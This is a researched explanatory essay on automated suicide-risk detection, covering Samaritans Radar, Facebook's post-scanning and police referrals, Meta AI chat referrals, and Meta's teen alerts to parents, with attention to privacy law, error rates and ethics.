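Samaritans Radar sent alerts about a person's tweets to people who followed them on Twitter, without the writer's knowledge. Samaritans, the British charity behind the app, has run a confidential helpline for people in distress since the 1950s. It launched the app on 29 October 2014, suspended it on 7 November after an outcry led by Twitter users with mental health conditions, and closed it permanently on 10 March 2015, deleting all the associated data. The app ran too briefly to show whether it could prevent a death. The charity defended it by arguing that the tweets were public, and a regulator answered that argument in detail.

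### How an alert reached a follower

A subscriber linked a Twitter account to the app, which the digital agency Jam had built. The app searched the public tweets of everyone the subscriber followed. Its trigger phrases included "hate myself", "help me" and "tired of being alone", according to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. Some of the phrases came from researchers at Cardiff University, who had analysed the language of websites where people express suicidal thoughts. One of them, Jonathan Scourfield, said in PsyPost's *How suicide prevention app alerts you to signs of distress on Twitter* (2014) that a first test with 300 young people had helped remove some false positives.

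When a tweet matched, the app emailed the subscriber. celesteh (2014), a Twitter user who signed up to see what would happen, recorded the alerts. The email said the tweet was from someone "who may be going through a tough time" and linked to a page showing the tweet and the question "Are you worried about this Tweet?" Clicking "yes" brought up advice, such as checking whether the tweet was out of character, gently asking how the person was, and passing on the helpline number. One email arrived about 20 minutes after the tweet and another after seven minutes. The first flagged tweet was a complaint that the response to a series of train suicides had been a Samaritans billboard instead of more money for mental health care.

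Subscribers couldn't choose whom to monitor, and the app neither told the people it monitored nor asked their permission. Suzanne Conboy-Hill (2014), in *Samaritans Radar*, found no filters at sign-up and cancelled straight away because she had no connection with most of these people beyond following them on Twitter. The petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar* (2014), started by the technology writer Adrian Short, put the number of monitored accounts at over 900,000 by 30 October. Three days later, 3,000 subscribers were monitoring more than 1.64 million accounts, or roughly 550 each, according to Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014).

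Most of the alerts seem to have been wrong. Digiday (2014), crediting The Register, reported that 4% of flagged tweets proved genuine. A commenter on *Samaritans Radar* (Baines, 2014), an early legal critique, had read that only 10 of the 258 accounts flagged on the first day belonged to people who were actually suicidal, which is about the same share. It isn't clear who decided which alerts were genuine, so the figure is only a rough guide to precision. It doesn't measure recall, because nobody counted the distressed tweets that contained none of the phrases.

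### The charity's case

Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* reports that Samaritans knew of people who had written about suicide on Twitter, received no reply and gone on to kill themselves. The Week's *Samaritans Radar* quotes Joe Ferns, the charity's policy director, describing a more ordinary case, in which a friend posts something in the early hours and less important messages have buried it by the time you look at Twitter on the way to work. Radar gave you a second chance to see the post.

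Samaritans Radar sent the alert to a follower who might know the writer, along with advice on what to say. No employee read the tweets, and no police officer visited the writer. Scourfield thought many people would consider this "benign surveillance", because it aimed to improve support from friends and did not involve professional intervention.

The case for these alerts is stronger than their 4% precision suggests. There were about 24 false alerts for each correct one, so sending them made sense if missing a real case was more than 24 times as bad as sending a needless email. Plenty of people would accept 24 pointless emails for one real chance to help a suicidal friend. This calculation assumes that subscribers keep reading the emails and that they are friends of the person flagged.

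The scientific evidence was weaker. Samaritans' launch announcement cited a 2013 study that found an association between the rate of at-risk tweets and suicide rates. A link between rates doesn't show that a particular tweet identifies a person in danger, or that an email to a follower makes that person safer. Scourfield, who supported the app, acknowledged that there was not yet strong evidence for any online approach to preventing suicide.

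The charity's launch FAQ, which Baines quotes, stated that all the data was public, "so user privacy is not an issue". The app ignored locked accounts, whose tweets only approved followers can read, and it alerted only people who would have received the tweet anyway. Ferns compared the app to an automated Twitter search. Outside the charity, celesteh tried the app and thought it much less invasive than Facebook, and an ethicist writing on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre did not find the privacy objection particularly convincing.

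### What an alert added to a public tweet

The best reply came from Paul Bernal, a law lecturer at the University of East Anglia. In *Samaritans Radar*, Bernal (2014) argued that the charity had treated tweets as either public or private, when they vary a great deal in how visible they are. An analysis from the end of 2013 had found that 60% of active accounts had fewer than 100 followers, and only some of those followers would be online at any moment. Someone with 40 followers who wrote at 3 a.m. could reasonably expect very few readers. A tweet that began with another user's name appeared only in the feeds of people who followed both accounts.

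Radar changed that expectation without revealing a single hidden word. Nissenbaum's five parameters show where the differences lie.

| | Tweet in a follower's feed | Radar alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The writer | Samaritans |
| Subject | The writer | The writer |
| Recipient | Followers who happen to be looking | Any follower who has subscribed |
| Type of information | A remark | The remark, plus a judgement that its writer may be struggling |
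| Condition of sharing | It soon drops out of sight, and the writer can delete it | Sent and stored without the writer's knowledge |

The type of information matters most here. Baines, a data protection specialist, pointed out that the app handled a "package" of the tweet and its own assessment of the writer, who had published only the tweet. *Samaritans RADAR monitors tweets* (2014), from the European digital rights group EDRi, similarly argued that the assessment could count as new personal data of doubtful accuracy. The app also changed the flow of information by storing it. Under the original FAQ, the app could keep flagged tweets for 30 days, along with a running count of flags against each person. Samaritans soon cut the period to seven days and removed the mention of the count, which Ferns described as left over from an earlier stage of development.

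### Hostile followers and self-censorship

Anyone could follow a public Twitter account without permission, so limiting alerts to followers did not restrict who could receive them. Samaritans assumed on its homepage that anyone who signed up cared about their Twitter friends, but a bully could also learn from an alert that their target was at a low point. A former Samaritans volunteer asked, "What if your stalker was a follower?" in a post that Baines quoted.

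Samaritans condemned bullying and advised anyone bullied because of the app to report it to Twitter, according to Civil Society's *Samaritans takes legal advice over controversial Twitter monitoring app* (2014). This was a poor safeguard because the target could report the abuse only after it had happened, and had no way to know that an alert had prompted it.

One commenter on Baines's post doubted that a stalker would need the app, since an obsessive person reads every tweet anyway. That is probably true of the most determined stalkers, but the app would have been more useful to a casual harasser who follows hundreds of people and would otherwise have missed a tweet showing distress. Such misuse was foreseeable, but there is no record of how often it happened. No confirmed case appears to have come to light in the nine days the app ran, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's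 data protection regulator, later noted that it had received no complaints indicating that anyone had suffered damage.

The other main objection was that people would stop posting. Users with mental health conditions had built support networks on Twitter, and they often used the phrases that triggered alerts. According to the petition, many people had already said they were censoring themselves or leaving, or that they would. How We Get To Next's *Why an App Monitoring Your Distress on Twitter Does More Harm* reported that some had locked their accounts or left. These reports came from critics during a campaign and, unlike later studies of self-censorship, do not try to measure the effect.

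If the effect was real, it worked against the app's purpose. Someone who stops tweeting about despair can't trigger an alert, or be noticed by friends who would have seen the tweets without one. According to the petition, some people also no longer trusted the helpline itself. Callers to Samaritans decide when to talk and how much to say, but on Twitter Samaritans was drawing attention to people who had not contacted it.

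Ferns first suggested that people who objected could make their tweets private, which would have cut them off from the wider community they valued. Samaritans then let individuals join a "whitelist" of accounts the app would ignore, a feature it had designed for organisations that often used the trigger phrases. Bernal argued that people had to know about the monitoring before they could opt out, and that anyone with bad experiences of mental health services might be afraid to put their name on another list.

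### The Information Commissioner's letter

The regulator wrote to Samaritans on 19 December 2014, six weeks after the suspension. Baines obtained the letter through a freedom of information request and published it in *ICO*, a post on his blog Information Rights and Wrongs. The letter applies the Data Protection Act 1998, which newer law has replaced.

Samaritans argued that the app did not process personal data and that, even if it did, the charity was not the "data controller", the legal term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. The regulator disagreed on both points. The app stored account identifiers that anyone could easily link to real people, and it singled those people out to treat them differently. Jam had built and hosted the software, but Samaritans had set up and promoted the service, which made the charity responsible.

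Baines had reached the same conclusion in *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014), on the same blog. Earlier that year, the EU's highest court had ruled that Google was the controller of the personal data its search engine processed, even though other people had published the pages, so comparing Radar to an automated search did little to support the charity's denial. Baines also pointed out that if Samaritans was not the controller, its subscribers presumably were, and a person who had signed up to look out for friends would have taken on a controller's legal duties.

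The law gave extra protection to "sensitive" data, including health information. Samaritans told the regulator that it had not aimed the service at people with mental health problems. The regulator replied that the charity had promoted Radar as a way to detect suicidal people, so some of the flagged tweets very probably contained health information.

Samaritans then relied on a provision that allowed the processing of sensitive data if the person concerned had deliberately made it public. This was its best legal argument, since nobody disputed that the tweets were public. The regulator said it was not enough, because organisations still had to treat people fairly when they used public information. It added that an email from a respected suicide-prevention charity would be taken more seriously than the original tweet, especially if the person who tweeted was never in distress.

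Fairness depended on how the processing affected people and whether they could reasonably expect it. The regulator thought it unlikely that Twitter users would expect certain words to trigger an email about their state of mind. Samaritans had neither informed them nor asked for their consent. It had carried out only parts of a privacy impact assessment, apparently because it believed public tweets raised few privacy risks. Most of the app's testers had some connection with the project, and many wanted it to succeed. The regulator also questioned whether a system with a reported success rate of 4% could be fair.

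In a statement on 4 November, the charity also argued that an exemption would probably apply because people's "vital interests" were at stake, a defence the letter does not address. Baines replied that this exemption covered processing that was necessary in a matter of life and death, when the organisation could not reasonably be expected to get consent. The regulator's guidance gave the example of a hospital treating someone after a serious road accident. Samaritans could have asked Twitter users for consent in advance, even though someone in crisis may be unable to give it.

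The regulator concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant" with the Act. The app was already offline by then. The letter was an assessment, not a court judgment, and imposed no penalty. Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently* (2015) reported that when Samaritans closed the app for good the following March, its chief executive, Catherine Johnstone, accepted that Radar was "not the right online tool".

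### What a better classifier would have fixed

The Guardian's *Samaritans Radar analyses Twitter to identify users at risk for suicide* (2014) reported that, at launch, the app's website described Radar as "not good at sarcasm or jokes yet". For The Register's *Yes, Samaritans, the law does apply to you* (2014), a reporter triggered an alert with a fake message. The article warned that subscribers would start to ignore the alerts if too many were false. A current language model would handle jokes, song lyrics and complaints about billboards much better than a list of phrases. Fewer false alarms would have given subscribers a reason to keep reading the alerts, kept many people from being wrongly labelled, and answered the regulator's point about the 4%.

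A more accurate classifier would not have stopped correct alerts from reaching hostile followers. Suppose the app sends 1,000 alerts, of which 40 are correct, and one subscriber in 20 is hostile. On average, hostile subscribers receive two of the correct alerts. A classifier that removes all 960 false alerts still sends them those two. If it also finds twice as many real cases, it sends them four, and without false alarms they have less reason to doubt the alerts.

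More accurate software would still have monitored people without their consent. It might also have made self-censorship worse, because a crude keyword search is easier to dismiss than a program that reliably detects when someone is unwell.

Because of these problems, the alerts needed to go to different recipients. Bernal and the petition both wanted people to opt in to being monitored. An opt-in version could let a writer name two or three friends to receive alerts and prevent anyone else from subscribing. Bernal thought even this was imperfect, because someone who agrees to be monitored may feel differently later, and having to ask for it to stop could itself be a burden.

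An opt-in version would also have reached far fewer people. People who don't expect a crisis, or who are hiding one, are unlikely to sign up in advance, and their friends may be the most likely to miss the signs. Samaritans covered 1.64 million accounts in five days only because it did not ask their owners for permission. Facebook's later system had similarly wide reach but sent its flags to the company's own reviewers.

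## Facebook's suicide detection and calls to emergency services

Facebook's suicide-detection system flags posts to the company's own staff, who can show the writer a message about where to find help or ask the emergency services to visit. This keeps alerts from hostile followers, but a post written for friends can lead police to visit the writer's home.

Facebook users had been able to report worrying posts for years. The company turned to automatic detection after it launched its live-streaming service, Facebook Live, in early 2016. The legal scholar Mason Marks recounts in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* that dozens of people broadcast suicide attempts on the service. In March 2017, Facebook announced its first use of AI to detect suicide risk, and that November it began extending the system beyond the United States.

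### The system Facebook described in 2018

Facebook (2018) described the system in an article by its engineers. In September 2021 the company added a note that the information might be outdated. Meta, as the company is now called, may have changed any part of the system since the article was published.

The engineers first tried keywords and phrases that experts associated with suicide, but these also caught jokes, such as one about having "so much homework". Facebook says words like "kill", "die" and "goodbye" are common in harmless posts. Early trained models also flagged too many harmless posts to be useful to the reviewers.

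Part of the difficulty was that the team had few posts expressing suicidal thoughts to train on and an enormous number that didn't. Most of the harmless posts were of little use for training, because a post about lunch looks nothing like one about suicide. The engineers got better results from posts that users had reported as possibly suicidal but that trained staff had judged harmless. Many of these were jokes like the one about homework, so the model had to learn to tell jokes from real warnings.

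The first text classifier cut each post into chunks of varying length. It gave positive weights to chunks that appeared more often in suicidal posts and negative weights to those more common in harmless posts. For example, if "kill myself" added 2 to a post's score and "so much homework" subtracted 2.5 (invented weights), a joke containing both phrases would score −0.5, while a post with only the first would score 2.

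A second classifier analysed the comments, where replies such as "Are you OK?" and "Can I help you?" suggested that friends were taking the post seriously. The engineers later added a neural network called DeepText, which could recognise words with similar meanings. They trained one version on comments from posts that staff had considered for an in-person response. People in immediate danger tended to get replies such as "Tell me where you are", while less urgent posts drew replies such as "Call anytime".

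The system summarised the comment scores in several ways, including their average and maximum. If nine comments score 0.1 and one scores 0.9, the average is only 0.18, but the maximum is 0.9, so the system can still detect that one friend is alarmed.

All these scores went into a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. The model also used the time of day, the day of the week, the number of reactions and whether the post was on the writer's own timeline. Experts had told Facebook that suicidal thoughts were common in the early hours and on Sundays. Text accounted for about 80% of the weight in the best version. The engineers ran a mix of classifiers to maximise recall.

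Facebook sent posts with a high enough score to the reviewers who handled user reports. If the reviewers thought the writer might need support, Facebook showed the writer helpline numbers and suggestions for contacting a friend. A specialised team reviewed the most serious cases again and could call the local authorities. Software also moved urgent reports up the queue. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, wrote in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* that those reports reached the authorities twice as quickly as others.

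Marks identifies a serious weakness in this design. Facebook had no medical records showing which writers later attempted suicide, so it trained the model on user reports and staff judgments. The model may therefore predict which posts look suicidal to a reviewer rather than which writers will attempt suicide. If reviewers regularly misread a certain kind of dark humour, the model will repeat their mistake, and checking its results against their decisions won't reveal the error.

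Concerned comments give the system strong evidence that someone is at risk, so it has much less evidence about people whose posts nobody answers. The software can still help when friends have already noticed, because a friend who types "Where are you?" may not know the person's address or whom to call.

### What Meta discloses now

Meta's *Suicide prevention* page describes much the same process in less detail. Software looks for worrying phrases and comments in posts and live videos on Facebook and Instagram, and staff contact the emergency services when they see an imminent risk. Meta uses the technology to get help to people "in many countries", but the page does not name them or give any precision, recall or threshold.

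The company has been more willing to publish how often it calls emergency services. Rosen gave the first count in November 2017, and a year later the company's head of safety, Antigone Davis, gave the total for the first year in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*. The latest count is in Meta's announcement *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*, which Deschamps (2026) reported for the Canadian Press on 16 July 2026.

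| Period | Published count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| One month, autumn 2017 | Over 100 wellness checks | Cases found by software |
| First year, to November 2018 | About 3,500 reports to responders | Cases found by software, outside Europe |
| 2025 | Over 19,000 referrals worldwide | Facebook and Instagram posts that suggested a credible risk |

The daily average was about 10 in the first year and 52 in 2025. These averages can't show how many more people the software found, because the first-year total excluded cases that began with a report from another user, while the 2025 total seems to include them. Meta describes the 2025 total as covering posts it became "aware of". The share found by software is probably large. Mosseri (2020) wrote in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* that technology had detected more than 80% of the US accounts that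 the company escalated to local organisations or emergency services between August and October 2020.

Even the early figures are hard to reconcile. Facebook reported "over 1,000" wellness checks in September 2018, about ten weeks before Davis gave the total of 3,500. Either the system made roughly 2,500 referrals in those weeks, or the September figure was out of date or based on a narrower count.

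None of the counts measures how many people were in danger. Facebook would not tell MPR News how many of the 3,500 cases were real emergencies, and it may not have known. Its spokeswoman Emily Cain told Marks that the company usually did not learn the outcome of a check because first responders kept that information confidential. Mark Zuckerberg nevertheless described the 3,500 as people "who needed help".

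Davis argued that publishing too much about how the AI worked could let people "play games with the system". That is a reason to keep the exact signals secret, since somebody planning suicide might learn which words to avoid. But it is a poor reason to withhold how many visits ended in treatment, an apology or injury, because nobody could use those totals to evade the software.

Better records alone would not show how many deaths the system prevents. Someone who is alive a month after a visit might have survived without it, so researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not receive help. *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour*, a 2022 research review, concluded that only large, well-designed studies could show whether such algorithms reduce suicides.

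### What happened after Facebook called the police

In December 2018, Natasha Singer of the New York Times reviewed four police reports on cases that Facebook had referred. According to a summary by Advisory Board, a healthcare research firm, the review suggested that the programme did not always work as intended. In one case, police found a woman whose post had raised concern. She told them she was not having suicidal thoughts, but they made her go to hospital for an assessment. Marks describes what appears to be the same case, in Ohio, and adds that the officers said they would take her there against her will if she refused.

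Her denial shows how little a person can do to correct a mistake once officers have arrived. It does not prove that the flag was wrong, because someone who fears being locked up has good reason to hide suicidal thoughts. The four reports are evidence that a Facebook post could lead to a compulsory hospital visit, but they cannot provide an error rate for thousands of referrals.

Cain replied that Facebook's efforts were "not perfect" and that the company preferred to err on the side of getting resources to people quickly. This is a good defence of sending a helpline message, which the user can ignore, but a weaker defence of sending the police.

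Referrals can also cross borders. In 2018, police in Mumbai reportedly went to the home of a 21-year-old who had posted a suicide note, after a Facebook employee in Texas contacted the Indian authorities. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* points out that Indian law lets the police authorise involuntary psychiatric intervention. Such a call sets off a response under laws and police practices that may be very different from those in the employee's own country.

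### Why the European Union was left out

When Rosen announced the international launch in November 2017, he excluded the EU "at present" without explaining why. Facebook later pointed to data protection laws that restrict the collection of health information. *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems* (Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues, 2021) attributes the exclusion to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. According to the paper, the GDPR requires specific consent to collect sensitive data about a person's mental health.

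Tara Hopkins, Instagram's public policy director in Europe, explained this in more detail in The Independent's *Instagram adds new self-harm tools that can automatically detect dangerous content*. After software flagged a post, a human reviewer might decide whether to send the writer help. Regulators could regard that decision as a "mental health assessment", which would give the information extra legal protection. Staff in the EU could still review a post if another user had reported it.

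Responding to a report does not require the company to scan everyone else's posts, although the reviewer reads the same words whether a user reported the post or a scan flagged it.

Facebook appears to have held the algorithm back from the EU while a regulator was dissatisfied with the safeguards, although Celedonia and colleagues say the EU banned it. In early 2019, more than a year after the launch elsewhere, Facebook approached the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead EU regulator, about expanding the tool, according to The Journal. GDPR.Report (2020) reported that the commission "strongly cautioned" the company against its first proposal because of concerns about safeguards. Hopkins maintained that running the technology was in the public interest.

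In November 2020 Facebook introduced part of the system in the EU. Mosseri explained that software could now make posts less visible if they probably broke the rules on suicide and self-harm, and delete those that very likely did. It still could not send a post to a reviewer who might offer help. The compromise protected other users from harmful material and kept the post away from Facebook's staff, but it did little for the person who wrote it if they were in danger. Deleting the post could make things worse by hiding it from friends who would have responded.

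Meta introduced the full system in the UK in April 2022, after talks with the health department and the data protection regulator. Britain had kept nearly the same privacy law after leaving the EU, so the GDPR's wording was probably not the only obstacle. Safeguards, national exemptions and the regulator's reading of the law must also have mattered.

In an update that month, Mosseri said the EU was still the only place where the software did not send posts to reviewers. It is unclear whether this remains true, because Meta's current phrase, "in many countries", is consistent with either case.

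### The case for letting Facebook do it

In *Ethics and artificial intelligence*, Facebook staff members Pawson, Muriello and colleagues (2018) defend the company's suicide detection on ethical grounds. They start from the expert view that one of the best ways to prevent suicide is for people in distress to hear from people who care about them. They argue that Facebook is in a unique position to help because it already connects those people. They describe how the company began by taking reports, then started sorting them by urgency, and later searched for posts itself. They say the team had to balance competing values in concrete product decisions at each stage.

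Facebook had a practical reason to start searching for posts that express suicidal thoughts. It says users never reported many of them, or reported them too late. A company that can find such a post within minutes, and knows how to reach the emergency services, may have a chance to help that no doctor or relative has. If it could find these posts but did nothing, many people would blame it for the deaths that followed.

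Relying on people to report worrying posts is also far from perfect. In The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017), Alicia Raimundo describes a visit from police after an acquaintance flagged song lyrics she had posted on Facebook as suicidal. The police took away her sharp objects and stayed for two hours. A reply to Marks in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* calls the existing system of worried friends and bystanders a "crapshoot". Its author, who used to work for a university police force, knew of no welfare check there that had escalated dangerously and was confident that some had saved lives.

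Human review also strengthens the defence of Facebook's system. With separate thresholds for a staff check, a helpline message and an emergency call, Facebook can tolerate many false flags at the staff check, where they mainly take up a reviewer's time and intrude on the writer's privacy. Emergency calls need a much higher threshold. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, a needless armed visit did a tenth as much harm as a missed case, so a visit was justified only if the probability of a real case was above about 9%. Meta has not published figures that would show whether its referrals meet such a threshold.

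The staff's main argument, that hearing from people who care helps, supports Facebook encouraging the writer to contact a friend. A visit from two officers whom the writer has never met needs a separate justification, and the best one is that the danger is too immediate for a slower response.

### Marks's objection to unregulated health prediction

Marks compares Facebook's tool with suicide prediction in hospitals. Hospital developers work with medical records under US health privacy law, need approval from an ethics board to study patients, and publish their methods in academic journals. Facebook faced none of those requirements. One hospital study covered nearly three million patients, but hospitals still used these models mainly for research because they produced many false positives and false negatives. Facebook was already using its predictions to send police to people's homes.

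Celedonia and colleagues argue that a company that collects and acts on mental health data behaves more like a healthcare provider than a reporter of warning signs. They reject the comparison between Facebook and a teacher who notices signs of abuse and tells somebody qualified to respond. They want regulators to impose duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality similar to a doctor's. They also doubt that users meaningfully agreed to the scanning, since most seem not to know about it.

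Marks's case is largely about what happens after a false flag. The researcher Greg Simon compared one to a false alarm from a car's blind-spot warning, which at worst makes the driver miss an exit. Marks accepts the comparison when the response is gentle, such as sending details of a counselling service, but not when it is a police visit. In January 2018, officers in Kansas went to the home of a student, John Albers, after a caller said Albers had threatened suicide on a video call. An officer fired 13 shots into the family's minivan as it left the garage, killing Albers. Later that year, police with guns drawn entered the home of the former army analyst Chelsea Manning after people reported her tweets.

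Neither case involved Facebook's software, so they show only how badly a wellness check can go. Automated detection increases that danger if it leads to more visits or sends officers to people who are less likely to be at risk. It could reduce the danger if it replaced poorly informed calls with better-informed ones, but nobody outside Meta can tell which has happened.

Another risk is needless detention and treatment, which Marks argues can be traumatic enough to make suicide more likely. In some countries, a referral could also expose the user to prosecution. When Marks was writing, attempted suicide was punishable by up to a year in prison in Singapore, where Facebook had its Asia-Pacific headquarters.

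A referral may also change what police are allowed to do. US officers normally need a warrant to enter a home, but they can go in without one if they reasonably believe somebody inside needs protection from physical harm. Marks questions whether a prediction of unknown accuracy can make that belief reasonable. A clear suicide note would presumably justify the belief, regardless of who found it. The objection is stronger when officers hear only that Facebook considers someone at risk and have no way to judge the evidence.

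Marks wants users to be able to opt out and delete predictions about themselves, but he does not ask Facebook to stop looking for people at risk. He also wants independent committees to monitor safety and effectiveness. He argues that gentle responses should come before police visits and that companies should not share predictions with third parties. Facebook says it never uses the predictions for advertising. Marks's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) also opposed a proposal for a second tool. The existing system took a snapshot of a user's activity, whereas the proposed one would have tracked each user's suicide risk over time, creating a continuous record of their mental state.

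If Facebook let users opt out, the system would miss some people it could have saved. Independent monitoring would avoid that harm and provide the evidence needed to judge the rest of the dispute.

### Whether a company is entitled to help

Even an effective system might be wrong for a company to run. Halsband and Heinrichs (2022) explore this possibility through two invented cases in *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence*. In the first, Alice is crossing an empty bridge when she sees Bob about to jump. She has a duty to help because he faces a serious loss, her help is necessary and likely to work, and helping requires little of her compared with what he stands to gain.

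In the second case, Dave runs a bridge maintenance company, and one of his safety cameras shows him Carol climbing over a railing. He must call the emergency services, but he has no duty to watch the cameras all night for people like her. Halsband and Heinrichs think Facebook, likewise, must report a danger that comes to its attention but cannot be required to search for one.

Facebook searches anyway, as if Dave installed better cameras, assigned staff to watch for suicidal people and went out to the bridges himself. Halsband and Heinrichs think good intentions would not give Dave the right to take on this role, because he lacks the training and duty of confidentiality that public rescue workers have. He would also know something that most survivors want few people to know.

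They accept that overriding somebody's wishes to prevent suicide can be justified when illness has impaired that person's ability to choose, but they set two conditions. There must be no morally better alternative, and the intervention must restrict the person's autonomy as little as possible. They conclude from the first condition that independent experts must be able to test how well the algorithm works, including whether it makes more mistakes about minorities. Facebook could show the algorithm to a competent authority without publishing it, as drug companies do with new medicines. They conclude from the second condition that everyone who handles the flags must keep them strictly confidential.

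The bridge cases make detection look easier than it is. A person standing outside a railing is almost certainly in danger, but a sad post usually doesn't mean an attempt is imminent. Halsband and Heinrichs reply that prevention should begin before anyone reaches the railing, and that early detection is Facebook's special advantage. But earlier detection will flag more people who would never have attempted suicide, which supports offering help early more than calling the police early.

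Confidentiality is also difficult to maintain once a company makes a referral. Reviewers can keep a user's name from colleagues, but they have to give it to the emergency services, and the company cannot control what officers write in their files. Doctors may also break confidentiality when a patient is in danger, but they usually know the patient, and a professional body can hold them to account for the decision.

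Halsband and Heinrichs criticise the EU's position as "all-or-nothing" and do not conclude that Facebook should switch the system off. They argue that governments have a duty to create conditions under which companies can help. The UK's agreement with Meta is closer to what they wanted, but it has not led Meta to publish error rates or outcomes.

### Emergency calls from conversations with Meta AI

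In 2018 the law professor Ryan Calo told MPR News that companies tend to introduce this kind of monitoring for something everyone agrees is terrible, such as suicide, and then apply it more widely. Meta still uses the system for suicide prevention but is extending it to a more private setting, conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. In July 2026, Meta said it was building a way to contact emergency services when one of these conversations suggests that an adult or teenager is at imminent risk of suicide.

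Meta presents detecting suicide risk in chatbot conversations as an extension of its work on posts, but the evidence is different. A private chat has no comments from worried friends, which Facebook once counted among its strongest signals. But it may contain far more detail than a post, and the chatbot can ask what the person means.

Reporting a chatbot conversation to the police changes the flow of information more than reporting a Facebook post. Someone who posts on Facebook expects other people to read it, even if they don't expect the police to, while someone who confides in a chatbot may have chosen it because no human was listening. If users learn that a conversation can lead to a police visit, those most afraid of hospital may stop being honest with the chatbot, which would give it fewer chances to direct them to help.

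The number of referrals could also grow quickly. Meta has not said how many people discuss suicide with its chatbot. If the number were similar to OpenAI's 1.2 million users a week, and Meta referred one in a thousand, it would make about 62,000 referrals a year, more than three times its worldwide total for 2025. A small change in the threshold could send thousands more officers to people's homes.

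Meta consulted more than 75 clinicians, but it describes them as reviewing the chatbot's answers to teenagers, not decisions about when to call for help. In the announcement, Meta does not give the criteria for an emergency referral, list the countries, or say whether a person will check each case first. It has promised such a check for a related feature, already running, that alerts parents when a supervised teenager discusses suicide with the chatbot.

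## Meta's alerts to parents about searches and chats

In 2026 Meta began alerting parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm terms on Instagram or Facebook, or seems to be at risk in a conversation with Meta AI. A parent may be able to help within minutes and without involving the police. But searches aren't meant for other people to read, so a parent can learn from an alert something the teenager has never told anyone. Parents also have far more power over a teenager's life than a Twitter follower or a Facebook reviewer.

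### How a search or a chat reaches a parent

Instagram already blocked searches for self-harm and suicide content and showed the teenager where to find help. The BBC's *Instagram to alert parents if teens search for self-harm and suicide content* describes the alerts as the first time Meta has told parents about these searches. Meta first announced them on 26 February in *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026). Parents in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada got the alerts first, followed by those in the EU, Brazil and India in May and the rest of the world by 13 August. Bell (2026), in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*, reported the extension to Facebook on 29 October.

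Meta alerts parents only if they and their teenager have both enrolled in its supervision programme, which links their accounts. Meta told enrolled parents and teenagers about the search alerts before turning them on, whereas Samaritans Radar monitored people without notifying them.

A teenager triggers an alert by making "a few" searches within a short period for phrases promoting suicide or self-harm, phrases suggesting that they want to hurt themselves, or plain terms such as "suicide". Searches about anxiety or depression alone don't trigger an alert, according to Women Love Tech's *The New Instagram Alerts Every Parent Should Know About*. Instagram counts attempted searches even when it blocks the results. Blocking may itself cause some of the repetition, since people who get no results often try different words.

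The parent receives an email, text or WhatsApp message as well as a notification in the app. Tapping the notification opens a full-screen message explaining that the teenager has repeatedly tried to search for terms associated with suicide or self-harm. The parent can also read expert advice on how to talk about it. Meta's description of the alert doesn't mention the exact search terms. Without them, a parent can't tell whether the teenager was looking for a method or researching the topic for a school project.

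The chat alerts began on 16 July in the same four countries, and Meta promised to extend them worldwide by the end of the year. Capital Brief's *Meta rolls out self-harm alerts for teen accounts* reports that in Australia they cover only 16- and 17-year-olds. Supervising parents could already see which topics a teenager had discussed with the chatbot. Meta has now built a separate AI system to find conversations that suggest a risk, including those with only a subtle reference to self-harm. Staff read every flagged chat before an alert goes out.

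| | Search alerts | Chat alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A few attempted searches within a short period | A conversation that suggests the teenager may be at risk |
| Staff review before an alert | Meta mentions none | Every flagged chat |
| Where they began | Instagram, then Facebook | Meta AI |

Without staff review, no stranger reads a teenager's searches, but obvious mistakes can reach the parent. Staff review of chats may be temporary, because Meta links it to the period while it is still improving its detection.

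### Caution as a choice of threshold

Meta says it chose to "err on the side of caution" with both kinds of alert, although this means it will sometimes notify parents when there is no real cause for concern. In setting its alert thresholds this way, Meta treats failing to flag a teenager at risk as far worse than sending a needless alert. That is reasonable if a needless alert leads only to an awkward conversation.

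A single search isn't enough to trigger an alert. Meta explains that too many unnecessary notifications would make them less useful overall. But counting searches measures persistence, which is only loosely related to danger, so the threshold can miss teenagers at risk. A teenager who searches for "suicide" once, sees the helpline number and closes the app won't trigger an alert, while one who tries four versions of the same search for an essay may well trigger one.

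The system also misses anyone who uses words that aren't on the list. It can't alert the parents of teenagers outside the supervision programme, so its recall among all teenagers at risk could be low even if it works perfectly for those enrolled.

Meta has not said that alerts about chats require repetition. Human reviewers can remove clear mistakes, such as a request for help with a story about a suicidal character, but parents still get an alert when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. The number of mistaken alerts therefore depends largely on how many conversations are ambiguous, and with teenagers that could be many.

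Meta has not published how many searches trigger an alert, over what period, or the full list of terms. It also does not give the number of alerts, an estimate of precision or recall, or the rate at which reviewers reject flagged chats. The rejection rate would be easy to publish because each review already produces a decision. Meta promises to keep checking whether the threshold is right, but nobody else can check it without these figures.

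### The case for telling parents

The experts Meta quotes argue that parents can't help with a problem they don't know about. Sameer Hinduja, co-director of the Cyberbullying Research Center, says enabling a parent to step in after such a search "can be extremely important". He adds that child safety experts had been asking for this kind of change. Vicki Shotbolt, who runs the British organisation Parent Zone, thinks the alerts should give parents more peace of mind. The UK online safety charity SWGfL also welcomed the alerts, calling timely information an important step in helping a child who may be struggling.

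Larry Magid, the head of the online safety group ConnectSafely, believes that teenagers have a right to privacy but that parents need to know if their child may be at risk of self-harm. On this view, parents need to hear about the rare conversation that suggests danger, but they don't need to read everything their teenager writes.

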